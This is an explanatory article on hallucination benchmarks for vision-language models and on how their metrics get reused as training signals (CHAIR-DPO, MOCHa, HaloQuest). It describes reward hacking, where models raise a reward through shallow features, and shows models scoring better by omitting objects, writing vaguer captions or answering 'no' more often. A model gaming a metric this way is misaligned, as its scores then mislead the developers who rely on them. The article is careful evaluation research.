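# Hallucination benchmarks as training targets in multimodal models

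## How hallucination in vision-language models is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Researchers call a statement in the output a hallucination if the image does not support it, for example if it mentions something that the photograph does not contain. They use benchmarks to measure how often this happens. A benchmark is a fixed set of images and prompts with a procedure for scoring the answers, and its metric is the formula that turns those answers into a number. Several hallucination benchmarks still in use in 2026 date from 2018 or 2023. Their metrics can also serve as training signals, so it matters exactly what each one counts.

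*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical model as having three parts: a vision encoder that converts the image into vectors, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. The language model takes the image vectors and the words of the prompt as a single sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written. The dependence on earlier words is one source of hallucination, because some words follow others so often in ordinary text that a model can produce them with little information from the image.

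*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the problem. For a photograph with no bench in it, a captioning system named Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The paper also found that captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make the errors one would expect from language habits alone.

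The bench is an object hallucination. If the caption had called the woman's black phone red, that would be an attribute hallucination, and if it had put the phone on a table when she was holding it, that would be a relation hallucination. Benchmark builders focus mostly on objects, but by one count objects account for less than half of the problem. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct about 1,400 answers from an open model called Muffin. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous.

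### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest of these metrics is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the bench caption. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

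The caption mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench. The bench is not in the photograph, so one of the three objects is hallucinated and CHAIR-i is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIR-s is 1/1, or 1.00, because the only caption in the sample contains a hallucinated object. Another system's caption for the same photograph, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scores zero on both.

Across the two captions, CHAIR-s is 0.50. CHAIR-i is 1/5, or 0.20, if one pools all the mentions, but 0.17 if one scores each caption separately and then averages. Benchmarks differ in which method they use. Papers usually report the scores as percentages, and lower is better. The two letters are easy to mix up. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) prints the formulas the wrong way round, although its results look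 like those in other papers.

CHAIR counts objects with a script, so it needs a fixed vocabulary. It uses the 80 object classes from MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. The script splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Two-word names need special handling so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

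The script determines which objects an image contains by combining the object labels from MSCOCO's segmentation (outlines of each object) with the captions people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced falsely high hallucination rates. The segmentation labels include dining tables, for example, but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call a "table." Human captions often omit objects that are clearly visible.

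CHAIR does not count objects outside the 80 classes. If the caption had added a lamp post behind the woman, its CHAIR score would not have changed, whether or not the lamp post existed. CHAIR also does not count errors in colour, number or position. Rohrbach and colleagues chose not to count omissions because they regarded a caption as a summary, which need not list everything in the scene.

Researchers currently draw 500 random images from MSCOCO's validation set and ask for a detailed description of each. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use this method with a limit of 140 tokens per description, while Fu and colleagues allow 512. The model usually tested is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In Jana and colleagues' experiments, its CHAIR-s is 47.8% when it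 always picks the most probable next token and 56.6% when it samples randomly from the more likely ones. Fu and colleagues report 51.2%. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore be due entirely to their settings.

These figures are also far above those of 2018, when between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test set contained an invented object. Today's models write a paragraph per image instead of the single sentence older systems wrote, so they have many more chances to make a mistake. Length probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though, because Li and colleagues still measured a CHAIR-s of 32.7% when they asked the first LLaVA for a short caption.

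Li and colleagues criticized how much CHAIR scores depend on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA's CHAIR-i rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked it to "provide a brief description" instead of "a short caption".

### Asking yes-or-no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces captions with yes-or-no questions. The evaluator asks questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" and checks whether the answer contains "yes" or "no". The original test uses 500 MSCOCO images, each with more than three labelled objects, and asks the model six questions about each image. Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are not, so half of the correct answers are "yes".

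The absent objects come from three sampling methods, and each yields its own set of 3,000 questions:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the image.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often across the whole dataset, minus those in the image.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image, but are missing from this one.

For the image of the woman on the phone, a random question might be about a giraffe, a popular one about a chair, and an adversarial one about a handbag.

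The last two methods are based on a pattern that Li and colleagues had found in captions from four models. Roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. In images with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random set, but only 81.4% in the popular set and 74.4% in the adversarial set. It recognised the objects that were present about equally well in all three sets, so nearly all of the decline came from answering "yes" when asked about absent ones.

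POPE's main score is F1, which combines two ratios. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects to which it says "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the five models, answered "yes" to almost every question. Li and colleagues therefore also report the percentage of "yes" answers.

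The POPE paper tested LLaVA with four wordings each of POPE and CHAIR to show that POPE is steadier. The standard deviation was 0.78 points for POPE's F1 and 3.22 for CHAIR-i. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of POPE's questions, and all four of its F1 scores were within two points of 66.7, the score for always answering "yes". Scores that stay near that value will look steady under any wording.

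A better argument for the test is that models' "no" answers were consistent with their captions in nearly all cases checked. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them when captioning the same images. MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of the 1,445 objects for which it had answered "no". However, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) later found in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that yes-or-no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions.

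The full version of POPE now also includes images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds a similar test on Pascal VOC, an older photo collection with 20 object categories. That test has one "yes" question and three "no" questions per image, so its scores are not directly comparable with POPE's.

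### Other object lists and AI judges

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines captions and questions. The team took its 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free repositories because models had already trained on the popular datasets. For every image, annotators listed all visible objects, including backgrounds such as the floor, and "hallucinatory targets", which are absent objects that a model is likely to describe as present.

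The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A script extracts the nouns from its answer and discards any that appear nowhere in AMBER's annotations. Call the remaining objects *R*, the objects really in the image *A*, and the hallucinatory targets *H*. Four metrics follow:

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

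$$\text{Hal} = 1 \text{ if CHAIR} \neq 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Suppose the photograph of the woman were in AMBER, and annotators had listed five objects in it, including the woman and the phone. The bench caption would again have a CHAIR of 1/3. Its Cover (coverage) would be 2/5, because it names two of the five objects. Its Hal would be 1, and its Cog would be 1/3 if "bench" were on the list of targets. AMBER reports each metric as an average over all images.

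The four metrics can rank models differently. In the original comparison, a smaller fraction of what OpenAI's GPT-4V mentioned was wrong than for the open model Qwen-VL (a CHAIR of 4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its answers contained some error (a Hal of 30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered 67.1% of the objects in the images, against 49.4% for Qwen-VL.

AMBER's questions cover existence, attributes ("Is the dog brown?" would be typical), and one relation, whether two objects touch. AMBER calculates precision and recall for the questions whose right answer is "no", the reverse of POPE's convention. This makes a large difference for a model that tends to answer "yes". The open model mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to nearly everything on POPE and had an F1 of about 67, but its F1 on AMBER was 18.9. The overall AMBER Score averages this F1 with 1 − CHAIR and does not include Cover.

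Object HalBench uses MSCOCO images and the two CHAIR ratios, but it uses ChatGPT to list the objects that each caption mentions. Yu and colleagues' version has 300 images and eight different prompts for a detailed description. They found that ChatGPT extracted objects with better precision and recall than exact word matching. ChatGPT never sees the image and is instructed to assume that the description is correct. For the bench caption, it should return the woman, the phone and the bench, and comparison with the MSCOCO labels then identifies the bench as a hallucination. The benchmark reports a mention-level rate (1/3 here) and a response-level rate (1/1). Unlike CHAIR-s, the response-level rate leaves out any answer that mentions no MSCOCO object.

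MMHal-Bench hands the whole verdict to a judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open-ended questions, one per image, which span eight types (among them attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there) and twelve topics. The original judge was a version of GPT-4 that could read only text. It therefore received a list of the image's contents and an answer written by a person, and compared the model's answer with those. Jana and colleagues use the later GPT-4o. The scale runs as follows:

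| Rating | Informativeness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very informative, with good analysis | No |
| 5 | Very informative | No |
| 4 | Somewhat informative | No |
| 3 | Not informative | No |
| 2 | Very informative | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat informative | Yes |
| 0 | Not informative | Yes |

If a question asked what the woman is sitting on, a detailed description of her on the bench could score at most 2. A reply that the image does not show what she is sitting on would score at least 3, because the judge's instructions allow a model to express uncertainty.

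Researchers disagree about how far to trust GPT-4 as a judge. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination, in a check on the answers of two models. Yu and colleagues concluded that it could not detect hallucinations reliably, because the reference texts leave out too much of what the images show, so they had people do that part of the scoring. The choice of questions also affects the ranking. Sun and colleagues designed the questions to make the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, and it scored 1.11, below the 1.55 of the 7-billion-parameter version.

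| Benchmark | What counts towards the score | Who or what does the scoring | What goes unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Invented objects in captions | A script with a synonym list | Omissions, attributes, relations, numbers, and objects outside the 80 classes |
| POPE | Yes-or-no answers about whether an object is present | A script that looks for "yes" or "no" | Free descriptions, attributes, relations |
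| AMBER (descriptions) | Invented objects, coverage, and inventions that annotators expected | A script that extracts nouns | Attributes and relations, and objects outside AMBER's own list |
| AMBER (questions) | Yes-or-no answers on existence, attributes and contact | A script that looks for "yes" or "no" | Free descriptions, and relations other than contact |
| Object HalBench | Invented objects in detailed descriptions | A language model extracts the objects, and a script compares them with the labels | Omissions, attributes, relations, numbers, and objects outside the MSCOCO classes |
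| MMHal-Bench | Hallucinations of any type, and informativeness | A GPT-4-class judge with reference texts | Details that the reference texts do not settle |

### How preference training and reinforcement learning work

To reduce hallucinations, developers often train a finished model further, most commonly with one of two methods. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, some procedure gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict human choices. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 comparisons in which people picked whichever of two answers had fewer hallucinations.

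Training does not maximise the reward alone. With *x* for the image and prompt, *y* for the answer, *r* for the reward and π for the probabilities that a model assigns to answers, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy of it from before training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would rarely write. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A learned reward is accurate only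 for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty a model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced the second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one marked better. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

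$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. A standard model of choice says that the probability of preferring the winner *y_w* to the loser *y_l* is σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Putting the two together gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

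$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)\right]$$

Here ρ_w is the winner's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and ρ_l is the same ratio for the loser.

The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on training.

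In this example, the winner is the caption that stops at the cell phone and the loser is the one with the bench. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the winner's ratio becomes four times the loser's. The loss then drops to 0.41 with β at 0.5, but only to 0.56 with β at 0.2. To reach 0.41 with β at 0.2, the winner's ratio would have to be 32 times the loser's. A low β thus lets the model move much further from where it started before the training signal weakens.

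In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs they had ranked by CHAIR-i. Before training, 35.0% of the model's AMBER descriptions contained an invented object. This fell to 18.4% with β at 0.5 and 14.7% with β at 0.2. Coverage also fell, from 51.7% to 48.7% and 46.6% respectively.

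The DPO loss does not include the reason one caption was preferred over another. The caption without the bench is more accurate, but it is also shorter (eight words against twelve), and DPO raises its probability whichever of these made it the winner. Yu and colleagues split the difference between two answers into three parts: the behaviour people prefer, shallow features that correlate with it, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the shallow features can end up reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. To address this, they had annotators rewrite only the wrong segments of an answer, so that the preferred and rejected versions match everywhere else.

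## How a hallucination metric becomes a training signal

Preference training needs someone to mark the better answer in each pair, and reinforcement learning needs a reward. People can supply both, but slowly and at a price. A hallucination benchmark already contains a procedure that turns answers into numbers, and nothing stops a developer from running the same procedure on training answers. Doing so creates a coupling, which means the sharing of a metric, data, object list, question format or judge between a benchmark and the training of the models it tests. There are four common routes to it:

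1. Developers label preference pairs with the metric. They score two answers to the same prompt and train the model towards the one with the better score.
2. Developers use the metric, or a near relative of it, as the reward in reinforcement learning.
3. Developers train on data that copy the benchmark's question format or contain its images.
4. Developers choose by the benchmark score, either among saved versions of a model (checkpoints) or among methods they might publish.

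A single project can take several of these routes. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) rejected 1 − CHAIR-i as a reward because a model could raise it by naming fewer objects, so they used an F1 score over objects. They computed this reward from MSCOCO's object annotations, chose the checkpoint by its performance on a validation set, and then reported CHAIR on MSCOCO.

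### Ranking answers with CHAIR

CHAIR-DPO, a method from Compagnoni and colleagues, labels pairs in the simplest way. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar open model built on the language model Llama 3.1.

The team started with LLaVA-Instruct-665k, an open dataset of dialogues about images for training models to follow instructions. For each image, they cut the dialogue at a random point, discarded the reference answer, and had the model write two answers. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves enough randomness for the two to differ.

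The dialogues come without object labels, so they ran DETR, an off-the-shelf object detector, on each image and treated every class it found as present and every other class as absent. They then searched both answers for the MSCOCO classes, using the synonym list from CHAIR's original code, and calculated CHAIR-i for each. The answer with the lower CHAIR-i became the winner and the other the loser.

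Suppose DETR finds a person and a cell phone in the photograph of the woman on the phone. One answer mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench, so its CHAIR-i is 1/3. The other mentions a woman, a cell phone and a lamp post. Lamp posts are not among the 80 classes, so its CHAIR-i is 0 and it becomes the preferred answer, whether or not the photograph shows a lamp post. DPO then makes the whole preferred answer more probable, including the mention of the lamp post. This version of CHAIR-i also counts every mention of an object, so the first answer would score 2/4 if it mentioned the bench twice.

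The team dropped pairs in which both answers had the same CHAIR-i, because neither could be chosen as the winner. Such ties include two flawless answers and two answers that differ only in colours, numbers or positions. This removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B. In every remaining pair, the answers differ in their rate of MSCOCO object errors, according to DETR's detections.

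Removing ties made the CHAIR signal purer, and the trained model mentioned fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones. When the team kept the ties and picked the winners at random, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AMBER CHAIR of 3.4% and a coverage of 48.4%, with β, which controls how closely the model stays to the original, set to 0.2. Without the ties, CHAIR fell to 3.0% and coverage to 46.6%.

DETR's mistakes become errors in the labels. If it misses a phone half hidden by the woman's hand, the answer that correctly mentions the phone gets the worse score. The scores may also overstate hallucination systematically. The original CHAIR supplements object labels with human captions because labels alone exaggerate hallucination, and a detector that outputs the same classes doesn't correct for this.

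The team then ran ordinary DPO training and used the metric once more to choose a checkpoint. They kept the one with the lowest CHAIR-i on 500 preference samples they had set aside.

Compagnoni and colleagues have a reasonable case for building the data this way. Human annotators cost too much to label pairs on this scale, and the usual substitute is a proprietary model such as GPT-4 or Gemini, which also costs money and complicates the pipeline. CHAIR-DPO needs only the model under training, a free detector and a script that captioning researchers have used since 2018. Because the script and detector are fixed, they give the same result every time, so another laboratory can rebuild the labels. The team also released its code and models. CHAIR-DPO left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a lower AMBER CHAIR score (3.0%) than HA-DPO (6.7%) and POVID (7.4%), two earlier methods that used GPT-4 to prepare their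 preference data. However, of the three methods, only CHAIR-DPO trained on the formula used in this comparison.

### What happened to the scores

All of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination scores improved by a wide margin, and the improvements mostly grew as β fell. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, CHAIR-i | 13.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
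| MSCOCO, CHAIR-s | 50.6 | 20.8 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 25.6 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Object HalBench, responses | 47.4 | 20.1 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| AMBER, CHAIR | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| AMBER, Hal | 35.0 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| AMBER, Cog | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AMBER, Cover (higher is better) | 51.7 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 |

Coverage is the only metric in the table that got worse, and it fell at every step. LLaVA-MORE-8B showed nearly the same pattern. At β = 0.2, its CHAIR-i on MSCOCO fell from 14.4% to 3.1% and its AMBER CHAIR from 8.1% to 2.6%, while its coverage fell from 53.2% to 49.7%.

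General benchmarks, used to check whether the training had damaged the models, gave mixed results. At β = 0.2, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning (from 1,474 to 1,519 points for perception and from 315 to 375 for cognition), and on the college-level questions of MMMU (from 34.2% to 35.2%). It got slightly worse on SEED-Bench, another broad test (from 61.6% to 60.7%), and on the diagrams of AI2D (from 56.4% to 54.7%). LLaVA-MORE-8B mostly got worse. Its MME perception score fell from 1,532 to 1,413, MMMU from 39.4% to 36.8% and AI2D from 61.8% to 59.0%, while SEED-Bench stayed at 64.1%.

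Compagnoni and colleagues call this regression "more than acceptable" given the drop in hallucinations, and it may be for many uses. If training had taught both models to see better, we would expect MME's perception score to rise for both. It rose by 3% for one and fell by 8% for the other, although their CHAIR scores improved by about the same amount.

### What training and test have in common

The three hallucination benchmarks differ in how much they share with the training.

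| | In training | CHAIR on MSCOCO | Object HalBench | AMBER descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | CHAIR-i | Same | Same | Same, averaged per image |
| Objects that count | MSCOCO's 80 classes | Same | Same | AMBER's own list |
| How objects are found in the text | CHAIR's synonym list | Same | GPT-3.5 | A noun-extraction script |
| Source of truth about the image | DETR | Human annotation | Human annotation | Human annotation |
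| Images | LLaVA-Instruct-665k | 500 from MSCOCO's validation set | 300 others from MSCOCO's validation set | 1,004 collected separately |

On MSCOCO, CHAIR-i is nearly the same as the training signal, so a large improvement in it is expected. Such an improvement confirms that DPO moved the model in the direction the labels favored.

The problem would be even worse if the test images were also in the training data, and there is some reason to suspect they are. The standard CHAIR test draws its 500 images from MSCOCO's 2014 validation split (*Look Carefully*, 2026). *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) describes LLaVA-150k, an earlier LLaVA instruction set, as based on MSCOCO's 2014 images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) notes that MSCOCO's 2017 training split includes the 2014 validation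 split, so a model trained on the 2017 training split and tested on the 2014 validation split is tested on images from its training data. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) lists a "potential overlap" between LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data and MSCOCO's captions.

None of this establishes that CHAIR-DPO trained on any of the 500 test images. Settling the question would require comparing the image identifiers of the two sets, a simple check that Compagnoni and colleagues do not describe. The information-flow paper took its test images from MSCOCO's 2014 training split and made sure that none of them had been used in its own training.

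It is also unknown how much an overlap would matter for CHAIR, but it can matter elsewhere. Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the ImageNet classification benchmark. It correctly classified 60.2% of the images that had an identical copy in its training data and 54.2% of the rest. Li, Zhou and colleagues used such overlap deliberately, building the benchmark POPEv2 from models' own training images with certain objects masked.

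### What the gain on AMBER shows

AMBER is the most informative of the three tests here because its images come from outside MSCOCO and its annotators wrote their own object lists. A lower score on it therefore cannot come from memory of MSCOCO images, and could not easily come from a habit tied to one synonym list.

The mention-level error rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 82% on Object HalBench, 74% on MSCOCO and 61% on AMBER. AMBER shares the least with the training, and 61% is still a large reduction on new images. Coupling alone does not explain the order, since the error rate fell more on Object HalBench than on the MSCOCO test, which shares more with the training. The baselines also differ, and AMBER's 7.6% left less room for improvement than Object HalBench's 25.6%.

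A rough calculation from the AMBER averages suggests that the model did not just write less after training, but was selective about what it left out. For every 100 objects in the images, the untrained model correctly mentioned 51.7 and, given its CHAIR of 7.6%, also mentioned about 4.3 that were not there. After training, it mentioned 46.6 correctly and about 1.4 falsely. Correct mentions fell by a tenth and false ones by two thirds, whereas dropping mentions at random would have reduced both by the same proportion.

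A model could become more selective without better perception, though, by learning to omit the kinds of objects it often gets wrong. The paper's sample descriptions suggest this possibility, because before training the models tended to end them with extra people, a chair, a bench or a cell phone, and these were often false. The drop in Cog from 4.2% to 1.3% fits this explanation, since Cog counts the objects that annotators expected models to invent, but it fits better perception equally well. Testing on images that do contain background people and chairs could distinguish the two explanations, because a model with better perception would still mention them.

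A few of the samples look like true corrections. Before training, LLaVA-MORE-8B described a man on a beach catching a yellow frisbee, and after training it wrote "volleyball". However, these examples are hand-picked. Some of the new details highlighted in them, such as a spreadsheet on a laptop screen and contrails in the sky, also fall outside the MSCOCO classes, so CHAIR would not have counted them as errors even if they were wrong.

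### MOCHa: a reward and a benchmark from one paper

*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2023) introduced both a training objective, MOCHa, and a benchmark, OpenCHAIR. The two have less in common than CHAIR-DPO and CHAIR do, even though they come from the same paper.

MOCHa is reinforcement learning with a reward made of three terms:

$$r = \alpha\,(1 - 2p) + (1-\alpha)\,B - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}$$

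Here *p* is a separate language model's estimate of the probability that the new caption contradicts a human-written caption for the same image. *B* is BERTScore, which measures how close the two captions are in meaning and so favours captions with enough detail. The last term keeps the model π_θ near its starting point π_0, like the KL penalty described earlier. The reward does not use an object list. The team set α to 0.5. If the new caption has the woman sitting on a bench and the human caption has her standing, *p* might be 0.9, which makes the first bracket −0.8.

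The training used MSCOCO photographs with their captions. For OpenCHAIR, the language model Llama 2 instead generated about 5,000 new captions in the style of MSCOCO's, with many less common objects, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture for each. People removed the 3% that came out badly. OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 types of object, thirty times as many as CHAIR. To score a model, a script extracts the objects from its caption, and a language model judges whether an image with the original caption would contain each one. The score is the share of objects judged absent.

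MOCHa and OpenCHAIR share the style of MSCOCO's captions, which serve as references in MOCHa's training and as seeds for the OpenCHAIR benchmark. Their formulas and images differ, as do most of the objects.

For comparison, the team ran TLC-A, an earlier method that steers a model away from MSCOCO object words in which it has low confidence, without changing its weights. The table gives results for two captioning models, BLIP-Large and BLIP-2 (with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model).

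| | CHAIR-i (%) | OpenCHAIR (%) | Contradiction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 2.3 | 19.2 | 0.244 |
| with TLC-A | 1.9 | 19.2 | 0.241 |
| with MOCHa | 2.1 | 18.3 | 0.206 |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 0.207 |
| with TLC-A | 1.3 | 17.0 | 0.206 |
| with MOCHa | 1.4 | 16.6 | 0.199 |

The TLC-A rows directly demonstrate coupling. The method works through CHAIR's object list and has the best CHAIR score for both models, ahead of MOCHa, but its OpenCHAIR score does not change. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the people who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method, but the lack of any transfer in both models is hard to attribute to chance.

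MOCHa shows a milder version of the same pattern. For BLIP-Large, the contradiction probability, which is part of the reward, fell by 16%, while OpenCHAIR, a metric outside the reward, fell by 5%.

OpenCHAIR sometimes flags real objects as invented. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked its classifications by hand and reported a balanced accuracy of 93% to 95%, against 77% to 90% for CHAIR. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on real and invented objects, which hides how many false alarms there are. In the sample for BLIP-2, OpenCHAIR caught all 54 invented objects but also flagged 42 of the 374 real ones, so 44% of its flags were wrong. These false alarms occur because the image generator draws things that the original caption does not mention, and a captioning model loses points for describing them correctly.

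A second problem appears in an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), in which the team trained BLIP-Large without the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Its OpenCHAIR hallucination rate fell from 27.0% to 24.1%, compared with 25.9% under the full reward. (This part of the paper gives higher rates throughout than its main results.) But CIDEr, a standard measure of agreement with human captions, dropped from 138 to 99. The model described a still life with oranges and a pitcher as "a painting of some items". The vaguest model therefore had the best score on a benchmark it was not trained on. OpenCHAIR's new images and objects did not prevent this because, like CHAIR, it counts only false mentions.

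### HaloQuest: one dataset for testing and training

With HaloQuest the coupling is part of the design. Wang, Bingham and colleagues, in *HaloQuest*, offer their 7,748 questions about real and AI-generated images both as a benchmark and as material for training, with 7,140 questions for training and 608 for evaluation. The questions come in three kinds:

- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as asking whether a man's earring is gold or silver when he wears none.
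- **Insufficient context:** the image cannot settle the question, such as how many wheels a camper has on the side facing away.
- **Visually challenging:** the answer is in the image but takes a careful look, such as the last letter on a sign.

Models answer in their own words. Human raters and a version of Google's Gemini then compare each answer with several reference answers.

HaloQuest trained four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, first on VQA v2, a standard set of questions about images, and then on VQA v2 and its own dataset together. By human ratings, accuracy on the evaluation questions rose from 11.2% to 33.9% for BLIP-2, from 9.7% to 25.8% for mPLUG-Owl, and from 18.3% to 35.5% for the larger of two MiniGPT-4 models. The models' VQA v2 scores held steady or rose slightly.

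No image appears in both parts of the dataset, so the models did not memorise the answers. The two parts otherwise match, with the same image sources, instructions to the question writers, filtering and three kinds of trap. After such training, the 608 questions measure how well a model handles new examples of the same kinds of trap.

Accuracy did not improve equally on the three kinds of question. The right reply to a false premise is to deny it, and the right reply to insufficient context is to say that one cannot tell. These two kinds make up 58% of the training questions. BLIP-2's accuracy rose from 5.0% in the original model, before any of this training, to 33.0% on false premises and from 1.7% to 29.8% on insufficient context, but only from 26.8% to 38.3% on the visually challenging questions. mPLUG-Owl shows a similar split. A good part of the gain in these two models may thus come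 from a new willingness to say "there is none" or "I can't tell". This is useful, and most models of the time lacked it, but it depends only partly on how well a model recognizes what is in the image. The larger MiniGPT-4 is an exception, with its biggest gain on the visually challenging questions (10.4% to 31.2%).

Wang, Bingham and colleagues also tested for transfer, using POPE questions about images from another collection, Visual Genome. MiniGPT-4 went from 72% to 80% correct on the random set and from 63% to 69% on the adversarial set. mPLUG-Owl went from 50% to 64% and from 51% to 57% on the same sets. This is better evidence than the HaloQuest score, since the images and the question format are both new. It doesn't show whether the models recognise more objects or are just more likely to answer "no", which raises the POPE score of any model that answers "yes" too often.

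Using a dataset for both training and evaluation also makes published scores harder to compare. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.1% on HaloQuest without using its training set (tested only on images without people), while the larger MiniGPT-4 scored 35.5% after training on it. Gemini's score measures how well it handles unfamiliar types of misleading questions, whereas MiniGPT-4 had already trained on similar ones. A leaderboard that lists both scores in one column has to state which models used the training set.

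### Choosing by the score

A benchmark can influence a model even if no training step uses it. Developers choose one checkpoint from the series that training produces, and this selection is a form of optimisation. Compagnoni and colleagues took care to keep the test sets out of selection by using 500 samples from the preference data. But they selected for CHAIR-i, with DETR's object detections as ground truth. Among checkpoints of equal quality, that rule favours the one whose errors CHAIR cannot detect.

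A method's settings can also be chosen using a hallucination metric. TLC-A needs a threshold for how confident a model must be before it may name an object. The recommended threshold makes 99% of the named objects correct on MSCOCO's validation set. Ben-Kish and colleagues found that BLIP-Large could reach 99% only by giving up most of the objects it would otherwise name, so they tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best CHAIR scores on that set. TLC-A's good CHAIR results in their table are therefore partly due to this use of CHAIR to choose the threshold, as well as to the shared object list.

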